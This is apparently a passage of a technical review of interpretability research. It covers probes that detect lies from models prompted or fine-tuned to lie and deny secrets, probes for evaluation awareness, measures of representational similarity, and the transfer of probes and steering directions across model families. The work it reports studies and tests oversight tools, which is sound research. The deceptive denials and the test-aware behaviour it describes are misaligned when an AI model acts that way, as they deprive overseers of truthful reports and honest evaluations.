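| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the Apollo probe flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. Yet its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold, which came from everyday requests, was in the wrong place for these conversations. Balanced accuracy alone therefore makes the signal look much weaker than it was.

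The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the design favoured it because the judge read the same kind of written reasoning that the experimenters used to verify the hidden beliefs.

The experimenters gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender secret in a system prompt to test whether training caused the drop or these particular lies are hard to detect however they arise. The Apollo probe did no better on this prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so training alone can't explain its failure on the trained version. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained version is consistent with damage from fine-tuning.

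The control covers only one secret in one model, and its result has another possible explanation. The follow-up probe learns from conversations in which a system prompt tells the model to lie, and the prompted secret also comes with an instruction to deny it. A probe that partly detects such instructions would do well on the prompted version, but it would have no instruction to detect once the experimenters train the behaviour in and remove the prompt. The organisms' denials also may not all be lies, since *Telling FIBS* raised doubts about one of them.

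Some probes can detect falsehoods that a model was trained to tell. The Qwen 3 models in *Censored LLMs* often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, because their developer trained them to censor these topics. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did almost as well at classifying these answers as asking the model to classify them itself. However, a truth probe trained on facts about the world is more likely to detect these falsehoods, which are about history, than the 13 organisms' lies about themselves.

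### Poor results elsewhere

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier benchmark of prompted and trained lies, with trained liars built on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Cooney and colleagues report that both the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. According to the November 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, detectors failed systematically on some types of lie, especially where the transcript isn't enough to show whether the model lied.

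Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one part of the benchmark, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous-knowledge question correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly under a harmful framing. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. It disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If all of those disputed lies were really honest answers, a perfect lie detector would have a recall of 66% and a balanced accuracy of (0.66 + 1) / 2 = 0.83. Label noise on this scale can make a good probe look worse than it is, but it doesn't explain results near 0.5.

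Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic also found in 2025 that probes like Apollo's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude differs from Llama in many ways besides capability, so this result alone can't confirm the worry it raised, that the method fails in more capable models. The upward trend across 31 models also makes that explanation unlikely, at least for prompted lies. Wang's group also tested 32 dishonest model organisms. Asking a model whether its own statement was truthful gave an AUROC of 0.82, and truth probes did worse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

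### Evaluation awareness across families

Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is a useful comparison because its labels don't depend on what a model believes. Each prompt is labeled by whether it comes from a test, so the labels are the same for Llama and Qwen.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied one recipe to 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-oss and Llama 3.1 families. They took 203 pairs of prompts that suggest either testing or deployment, computed the mean difference at every layer, and used the result to score 400 new prompts. They report that the signal grows with model size following a single power law, with minor differences between families.

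Two of their choices weaken this conclusion. First, they measure success as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as 0.8. This is reasonable if the question is whether a model's hidden states contain the information. But if high scores mean "test" in one model and "real use" in another, the two probes are not interchangeable, and this measure doesn't show the difference. Such reversals are common with deception too. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested reversed significantly on at least one new dataset. Second, they left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because its results were anomalous, citing reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training. In their appendix, Qwen's signal doesn't grow with size and peaks in the late layers, so the law doesn't hold for every family they tested.

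Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same prompt pairs and test set on more sizes per family, and also asked each model outright whether a prompt was a test:

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
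| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, the AUROC goes up and down in Qwen but only down in Gemma 2. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions, so simple contamination of that kind doesn't explain Qwen's behaviour. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had the highest AUROC, but it was at chance when asked and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. It seems unlikely that this model is the most aware of being tested.

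The best layers suggest what some of these probes might be measuring. Manek records the hidden states as they enter each layer, and in Qwen 2.5 14B the best layer is the first of 48. There, each hidden state is just the token's starting values, and the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. A score averaged over the prompt can therefore depend only on which tokens occur in it. The probe can't be detecting a representation of the test setting as a property of the whole prompt, which Manek cautiously suggests larger models may have early on. In Qwen 2.5 3B, whose best layer is almost the last, the probe could be using something quite different, even though the two models' AUROCs are only 0.04 apart.

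Format is another candidate. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote user requests in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test prompts written as casual conversation. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and detected all of the conversational test prompts. Those conversational prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, however, so the new probe may have succeeded partly by learning to recognise that dataset.

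### Why might a probe do worse in one model?

A low score could mean that the model represents the concept only faintly, in which case other detectors should also score low in the same model. This fits Qwen 3 4B, which has the lowest or joint lowest score of any model on both probes and on the unrelated questions. It doesn't fit Gemma 4 31B, where the follow-up probe scores 0.68 but the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions reach 0.95 and 0.94. A problem with the follow-up probe is a more likely explanation for that low score than a faint representation in Gemma.

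Bad labels would also lower every detector's score, so a detector that does well on the same labels is some evidence that random mislabelling isn't the main problem. When Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt. But the team's fine-tuned Gemma 3 detectors did very well on familiar lie types, which they couldn't have done if the labels were mostly random. Consistent mislabelling, such as labelling role-play as lying, is harder to rule out because a trained detector can learn the mistake.

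The choice of layer can make two models look different when they aren't. Always probing at 97% of a model's depth would use the best layer in Qwen 2.5 3B but one far from the best in the 14B model. Searching every layer solves this problem but adds a smaller one. With 400 test prompts, half of each kind, a useless probe typically scores within about 0.03 of 0.5 at any one layer, but the best score across many layers will be further from 0.5 by luck. Larger models usually have more layers, which increases this effect. Cooney and colleagues avoided it by choosing layers on separate prompts and questions, but the lies were still prompted, and the best layer may be different in a model trained to lie.

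Finally, the probe may be measuring something other than deception in that model. Neither high nor low accuracy is good evidence about this. The Apollo probe scores 0.95 in Qwen 3.5 27B, GLM 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B. With the instructions of Natarajan and colleagues, the scores become 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90, so the three probes were less similar than they first appeared. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, the replication of August 2026, found nearly equal AUROCs in five models on familiar data, but these did not show whether the probes measured deception.

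Unequal scores are just as ambiguous, because two probes can detect the same concept with different amounts of noise. Suppose the Llama and Qwen probes both respond only to deception, with normally distributed errors. In Llama, deceptive replies score two standard deviations above honest ones on average, and the AUROC is 0.92. In Qwen, the gap is one standard deviation and the AUROC is 0.76. If the experimenter averaged the Qwen scores of four rewordings of each reply, and their errors were independent, the noise would halve and the AUROC would rise to 0.92. Averaging would not fix a probe that detects role-play instead of deception, because all four rewordings would contain the same role-play.

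## How can the internal representations of two models be compared?

Two probes with the same AUROC may rely on different information, so researchers have also tried to compare the hidden states themselves. Each model's axes are arbitrary, as the rotation example showed, so a comparison needs something that both models share, usually a set of texts. An experimenter runs the same texts through Llama and Qwen and records one hidden state per text from each model. This produces two tables whose rows match, one per text, but whose columns don't correspond.

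### Four tools

In the rotation example, the deception direction was (2, 1) before the quarter turn and (−1, 2) after it, and the cosine between the two was 0. Now choose two reference texts, called anchors, with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original model. The turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). An anchor representation replaces the direction's coordinates with its cosine to each anchor:

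original: (2, 1) · (1, 0) / √5 = 0.894 and (2, 1) · (0, 1) / √5 = 0.447

rotated: (−1, 2) · (0, 1) / √5 = 0.894 and (−1, 2) · (−1, 0) / √5 = 0.447

With 300 anchors, every model gets a description of 300 numbers, whatever its size, so the mismatch disappears. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes how Moschella and colleagues used similarities of this kind to connect the input half of a model trained in one language to the output half of a model trained in another, without fitting any map between them.

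Rotation and uniform scaling don't change anchor representations, but uneven stretching does. If the second coordinate is three times as large in the other model, the direction (2, 1) becomes (2, 3), the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the cosines change from 0.894 and 0.447 to 0.555 and 0.832. Anchor representations also lose any part of a direction that is perpendicular to all the anchors, because its only effect is to shrink every cosine in the same proportion.

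Centred kernel alignment (CKA) in effect uses every text as an anchor for every other. One subtracts each model's average hidden state, computes the dot product between every pair of texts, and compares the two resulting tables. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

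where X and Y hold the centred hidden states, with one row per text, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotation doesn't affect it because dot products survive rotation: the honest and deceptive means have the dot product (1, 0) · (3, 1) = 3 before the quarter turn and (0, 1) · (−1, 3) = 3 after it.

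Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They found the layer in the same position 99.3% of the time with CKA and 45.4% of the time with linear regression. Like anchors, CKA is sensitive to uneven stretching. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two representations can align exactly by the paper's definition and still have a low CKA if one of them repeats some features or scales them unequally.

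Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores much more. For each text i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and counts how many are the same:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If four of a text's ten nearest neighbours in Llama are also among its ten nearest in Qwen, that text scores 0.4. The score would be the same even if the neighbours were much further away in one model than in the other, and texts beyond the tenth neighbour don't affect it.

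The remaining tool estimates the alignment itself by finding the matrix W that brings Wx closest to y, where x and y are the two models' hidden states for the same text. If W can be any matrix, this is linear regression. If W has to be a rotation (in practice, possibly combined with a reflection), the best choice is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, and the rows of X and Y are the hidden states. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a good fit shows that the two spaces have nearly the same shape. A general linear map can also stretch and shear, so a good fit shows only that one model's hidden states can be computed linearly from the other's, and the reverse may not hold. Both kinds of map need testing on new texts, because an unrestricted map can fit almost any data perfectly when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

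### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The present debate started when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They claimed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. According to the hypothesis, images and texts are like different shadows of the same world, and vision models and language models recover the same structure from them.

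One proposed explanation for why different models develop similar representations is that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. Larger models are also more likely to find the best option, and training favours simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues prove that models converge in an idealised world made of discrete events. Each model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. After enough training, the dot product of two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Models trained on pictures of the events therefore end up with the same dot products as models trained on text about them. The proof requires each observation to identify its event uniquely, and Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can't easily convey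 "I believe in the freedom of speech". Deception can be hard to identify even from text, as the airline chatbot's reply about refunds showed.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions, and better language models had a higher neighbour overlap with the vision models. But the overlap only reached 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

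Some philosophers accept the measurements of alignment but reject the conclusion that representations converge to a statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that they can't, because such a model isn't itself a representation. Landau and Keren, who applied Fodor's disjunction problem to this kind of evidence, add that some of the measured alignment could be spurious correlation.

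### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. Two unrelated representations don't have a CKA of 0, because with many dimensions and few texts, some columns of one table will match columns of the other by accident. CKA adds up squared covariances, so these accidents accumulate instead of cancelling out. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA under random pairing as

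√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of texts and D is each model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its hidden states spread. With 1,024 texts, two models with an effective dimension of 50 have a chance CKA of 0.05. At an effective dimension of 400, it is 0.39. Wider models can therefore look more alike without being so.

Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, that means choosing from 32 × 42 = 1,344 pairs. Searching for the best layers inflates scores by chance, as it does with probes, and the inflation is greater in deeper models.

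Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance would produce:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.

2. Shuffle the rows of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and again keep the highest score.

3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their simulations). Set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of all these scores, with the real one included.

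4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and the threshold is 0.40. Its corrected score is 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17. A larger model has a CKA of 0.60 but a threshold of 0.52, so its corrected score is also 0.08 / 0.48 = 0.17, and by this measure it is no better aligned with the vision model despite its higher CKA.

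Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure based on fitted rotations, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

The trend in neighbour overlap survives correction for chance because the chance level, k / (n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, doesn't depend on the model. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01 for every pair of layers, and subtracting the same number from every score can't remove a trend. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models had similar sets of nearby items but not similar distances to them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

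Losing the trend removes most of the evidence that more capable models are more alike in their overall geometry, but two models can still be far more similar than expected by chance.

### Replies and refinements

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few to test this agreement. If a small collection contains only two cars, they will be neighbours in both models. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. They conclude that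 vision and language models share broad categories but not the fine structure within them.

Shi and colleagues think overlap fell partly because the larger comparison measures something different, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. In their own tests, overlap fell quickly for vision-language pairs, more slowly for pairs of vision models, and barely at all for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Two language models may therefore share more fine-grained structure than the vision-language results suggest, though copies of one model are a much easier case than Llama and Qwen.

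They also question the lost CKA trend. Chance CKA differs from layer to layer, and the threshold for a maximum follows the layers with the highest chance level. Those needn't be the layers where the real similarity is highest. These are the rank correlations between CKA and model size in four families of language models, each compared with vision models:

| Family | Highest CKA over all layers | After the correction |
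|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. These trends are fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends are based on only three model sizes each, and at the middle layer of BLOOMZ, preprocessing the hidden states differently changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

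In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that local versus global is the wrong contrast. They connected all items into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links every item, and counted the links that two models shared. This measure spans the whole space but ignores distances, and its trend remained after the correction. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree. In their view, models converge on which items are related but much less on how far apart they are. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

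Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction in a model's hidden states that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then measured how similarly two models arrange these directions, using a version of CKA with a chance level of 0. Between families, similarity rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Ordinary hidden states gave a similarity of 0.76. Gemma 3 was somewhat less similar to the others, at 0.66 to 0.71.

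They then fitted rotations on some of the words and used those rotations to map the directions of other words from one model to another. Between language models, a rotation performed 92% as well as the best linear map. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, it performed 84 to 85% as well. In that sense, the directions in language and vision models approximately match after a rotation.

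The match is only approximate. Between language models and image classifiers, both kinds of map had only 20 to 27% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Where a linear map works, a rotation works almost as well, but neither transfers everything. Between language models, most of the linear map's advantage over a rotation comes from rescaling individual axes. Murphy and Brostow point out that the normalisation step fixes the angles within each model, but this doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. They suggest that the Platonic hypothesis might explain the similarity.

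How similar two models appear also depends on whether one compares their hidden states or the effects of those states on the output. Some vision models trained without labels resembled language models in their hidden states but not in these effects. In Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text, the hidden states for images did not detectably resemble those of language models, but the directions defined by their effects did. A probe reads hidden states and steering relies on their effects, so two models could match for probing but not for steering, or the reverse.

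### Which differences are allowed?

These disagreements are partly about what counts as "the same". Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim that representations converge has no definite truth value until one states which transformations leave a representation the same.

If we allow only rotations, reflections and shifts, all distances have to match. The hidden states of Sadeghi and Becker's Llama and Gemma models have such different scales that the claim of convergence would then be false for an uninteresting reason.

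If we allow any invertible linear map, very different representations can count as the same. For example, if two texts are at (1, 0) and (3, 1) in one model and at (5, 2) and (0, 1) in another, some linear map sends the first pair exactly to the second. This works for any two pairs of points, as long as the points of each pair don't lie on one line through the origin. It also works for 1,000 texts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where even random numbers could almost certainly be mapped perfectly onto Llama's hidden states. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps can't distinguish any two representations that are at least as wide as the number of texts, provided the texts' hidden states are linearly independent. Finding convergence with such a measure would then be uninteresting.

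CKA and neighbour overlap fall in between, since they allow rotation and uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues complain that researchers often pick a measure without deciding which transformations it should allow. They argue that it must at least allow every transformation that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Rotating the whole hidden space is one such transformation, which rules out comparing models by raw cosines.

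Beyond that minimum, the choice should depend on how the representation will be used. If the second coordinate is three times as large in another model, a mean difference of (2, 1) becomes (2, 3), but a probe with weights (2, 1) has to become (2, 1/3) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical before the stretch and now have a cosine of 0.68. A rotation would have kept them identical. The stretch also affects the Apollo recipe, because the recipe penalizes large weights and the enlarged coordinate needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. Two models that differ only by a stretch can therefore have different Apollo probes, even though a linear probe that gives the same scores exists in both. Anyone who asks whether that recipe finds the same thing in both models shouldn't treat stretching as harmless.

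The result of a comparison also depends on the texts used. Yao and colleagues note that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another, and *Contravariance Theory* warns that a CKA score normally applies only to the sampled inputs. A high score on Wikipedia captions is therefore weak evidence that two models process their own lies in similar ways.

### Similar spaces, different concepts

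Even if the texts include lies, a similarity score for the whole space can hide a disagreement about deception. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA can be written as

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along the i-th principal component in one model, μⱼ is the same for the j-th component in the other, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two components across the texts.

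Suppose the hidden states of both models vary along just two components. The larger one, with variation 100, follows the topic of the text in both models. The smaller one, with variation 1, follows deception in Llama but something unrelated in Qwen. Then

CKA = (100 × 100 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 0) / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

The two models disagree completely about deception, and it costs them 0.0001.

Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness. If 10 of 1,000 texts are deceptive and the two models share none of those ten texts' neighbours, the average overlap falls by at most 0.01. A map fitted on neutral texts may not be tested on deception at all, because a direction has almost no influence on the fit if those texts hardly vary along it.

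There is also some evidence that models' representations are less alike for rarer concepts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, and found a higher neighbour overlap for common English words than for rare ones. The pattern is consistent with noise in each word's representation that is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. A high average overlap for common words is therefore a poor guide to how well two models agree on rarer concepts, although how often a model has seen the word "lie" isn't the same as how often it has learned from cases of lying.

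Conversely, if the smaller component varies with deception in both models and the larger ones are unrelated, the formula gives 1 / 10,001, or about 0.0001. The spaces look entirely different by this measure, but a linear probe for deception could work perfectly in both.

An experimenter could give deception more weight by pairing honest and deceptive replies on the same topic, subtracting one hidden state from the other, and computing CKA on the differences. This would largely cancel out the topic. But if the deceptive replies also contained more role-play, the differences would reflect that too, and two models could score highly because they represent role-play similarly.

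## Does a direction found in one model work in another?

An alternative to comparing whole hidden spaces is to translate a direction from one model into another model's space and test whether it still works there. The translation uses either a map fitted on texts that both models process or similarities to shared anchor texts. If a translated Llama probe detects lies in Qwen, it must rely on something that Qwen's hidden states also contain.

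### Probes and steering directions need different rules

Suppose a map turns the hidden states of model A into those of model B:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where M is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. A steering direction δ is a displacement, something one adds to a hidden state. Adding it to h_A moves the mapped state by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

so B's version of the steering direction is Mδ.

A probe w is a formula that turns a hidden state into a score. To use A's probe in B, one maps B's hidden state back into A's space with a reverse map, h_A ≈ R h_B + c, and scores it there:

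w · h_A ≈ w · (R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw) · h_B + w · c

where Rᵀ, the transpose of R, is R with its rows and columns swapped. B's version of the probe is therefore Rᵀw. The constant w · c adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

A change of units works the same way. Switching from metres to feet multiplies lengths by 3.28 but divides prices per unit length by 3.28. A steering direction changes like the length, and a probe changes like the price.

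Translating a probe with the wrong rule can reverse how it ranks two replies. In the stretched model from earlier, B's second coordinate is three times A's. A's probe (2, 1) gives a deceptive reply at (3, 0) a score of 6 and an honest reply at (1, 1) a score of 3. In B, the two replies are at (3, 0) and (1, 3), and the correctly translated probe (2, 1/3) gives them the same scores. Translating the probe as if it were a displacement gives (2, 3), which scores the deceptive reply 6 and the honest reply 11, so the honest reply is ranked as more deceptive.

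The two rules generally differ, but they agree when the map is a rotation, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. If the two models have hidden states of different lengths, M has no exact inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker fit the forward and reverse maps separately.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using one layer in each. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts without any concept labels, so a mapped direction could work only if the map happened to match it to the other model's direction for the same concept.

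They judged each carried probe against the target model's own. If the target's probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried one 0.89, the carried probe keeps (0.89 − 0.5) / (0.96 − 0.5) = 85% of the performance above chance. For steering, they carried the mean difference and compared its effect with that of the target's own mean difference, at the same side effect on unrelated text. These are the shares kept:

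| Transfer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance, and the steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect. The probe kept a larger share than the steering direction in 11 of the 12 cases.

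However, AUROC overstates how much performance the transferred probes keep, because it can't rise above 1. If the average deceptive and honest scores are 2.66 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.97. Removing a third of that distance lowers it only to about 0.90, which is still 84% of the original performance above chance. The transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the distance and, by that measure, did better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases.

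Sadeghi and Becker decided beforehand to call a probe or steering direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By this rule, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering results fell between 50% and 80%. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

Part of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48 to 70% of the variation in the target's hidden states on new Wikipedia texts, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The fit was worst for truthfulness, at 13 to 26%, yet the truthfulness probes transferred well. Apparently a map can miss most of the variation in the hidden states and still preserve the small part that a probe uses.

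As controls, Sadeghi and Becker swapped the rules for probes and steering. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their performance above chance. Gemma's truthfulness direction, carried into Llama and Qwen with the probe rule, steered them slightly the wrong way. With the steering rule, it had 62% and 69% of the effect of those models' own directions. Anyone who used one rule for both purposes could have concluded that Gemma had little in common with the other two models.

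A direction carried over from another model can also work without resembling the target model's own. The Llama and Qwen sentiment directions, once carried into Gemma, had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as that mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker explain that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. A researcher who only compared the directions after alignment, without steering with them, would have missed what the models share.

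People wrote the texts for both concepts, so every text had the same label in all three models. A third concept, whether a model can answer a trivia question, is more like lying because its labels depend on the model. Probes for this concept carried from one model to another kept 89 to 96% of their performance above chance, even though the labels agreed only moderately between models. But the models had declined to answer most of the questions labelled "unknown" (68 to 92%, depending on the model), so the probes may have been predicting refusal more than lack of knowledge.

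All these results depend on picking one layer in each model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network that builds the activations at each target layer from a weighted mixture of the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. It tests this method on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Allowing only one source layer for each target layer makes the map clearly worse, so there may be no single Qwen layer that corresponds to layer 14 of Llama.

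They also transferred probes that detect hallucination (confident wrong answers) on trivia questions. The average AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the relative sizes of the models. The best method that paired layers by depth reached 0.65 to 0.66. These results are well below those for truthfulness, but the task is different. Two models don't get the same questions wrong. Also, a transferred probe that detects only question difficulty would do moderately well in both.

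### Ten concepts in five families

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) makes the largest claim of agreement. Kim and Han computed a mean-difference direction for each of ten concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B, and described each direction by its cosines to 300 anchor texts. Two models' descriptions of the same concept had an average cosine of 0.79 when both models were among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 when one was Gemma.

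They then trained classifiers on the anchor descriptions of prompts in four of the models and tested them on the fifth, holding out each model in turn. For the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, the average AUROC for telling positive from negative examples of a concept was 0.95, and a classifier that had to name the concept was right 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For Gemma, the figures were 0.74 and 16%.

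Deception was not among the ten concepts. Six of them show how much the results depend on which texts are compared:

| Concept | Texts compared | Similarity among the four | Similarity to Gemma | AUROC in the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Maths word problems and exam questions without maths | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | Toxic online comments and news articles | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
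| Factuality | Exam questions and opinion-survey questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative sentences from film reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Emotion | Angry and joyful messages | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

For the first three concepts, the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. A probe can get a perfect toxicity score by distinguishing online comments from news articles, whether or not the comments are toxic. The factuality direction may only separate exam questions from survey questions. AUROC was lower for refusal, sentiment and emotion, where the positive and negative examples come from the same dataset. The label "refusal" can still mislead, because that direction compares types of request and doesn't measure whether the model refuses them.

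Some of the anchors come from the same benchmarks as the test examples, although Kim and Han checked that no prompt appears as both. For example, some anchors are maths benchmark problems, and a direction pointing towards that benchmark will have a high cosine with them in every model. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect the models' shared ability to recognise familiar kinds of test question.

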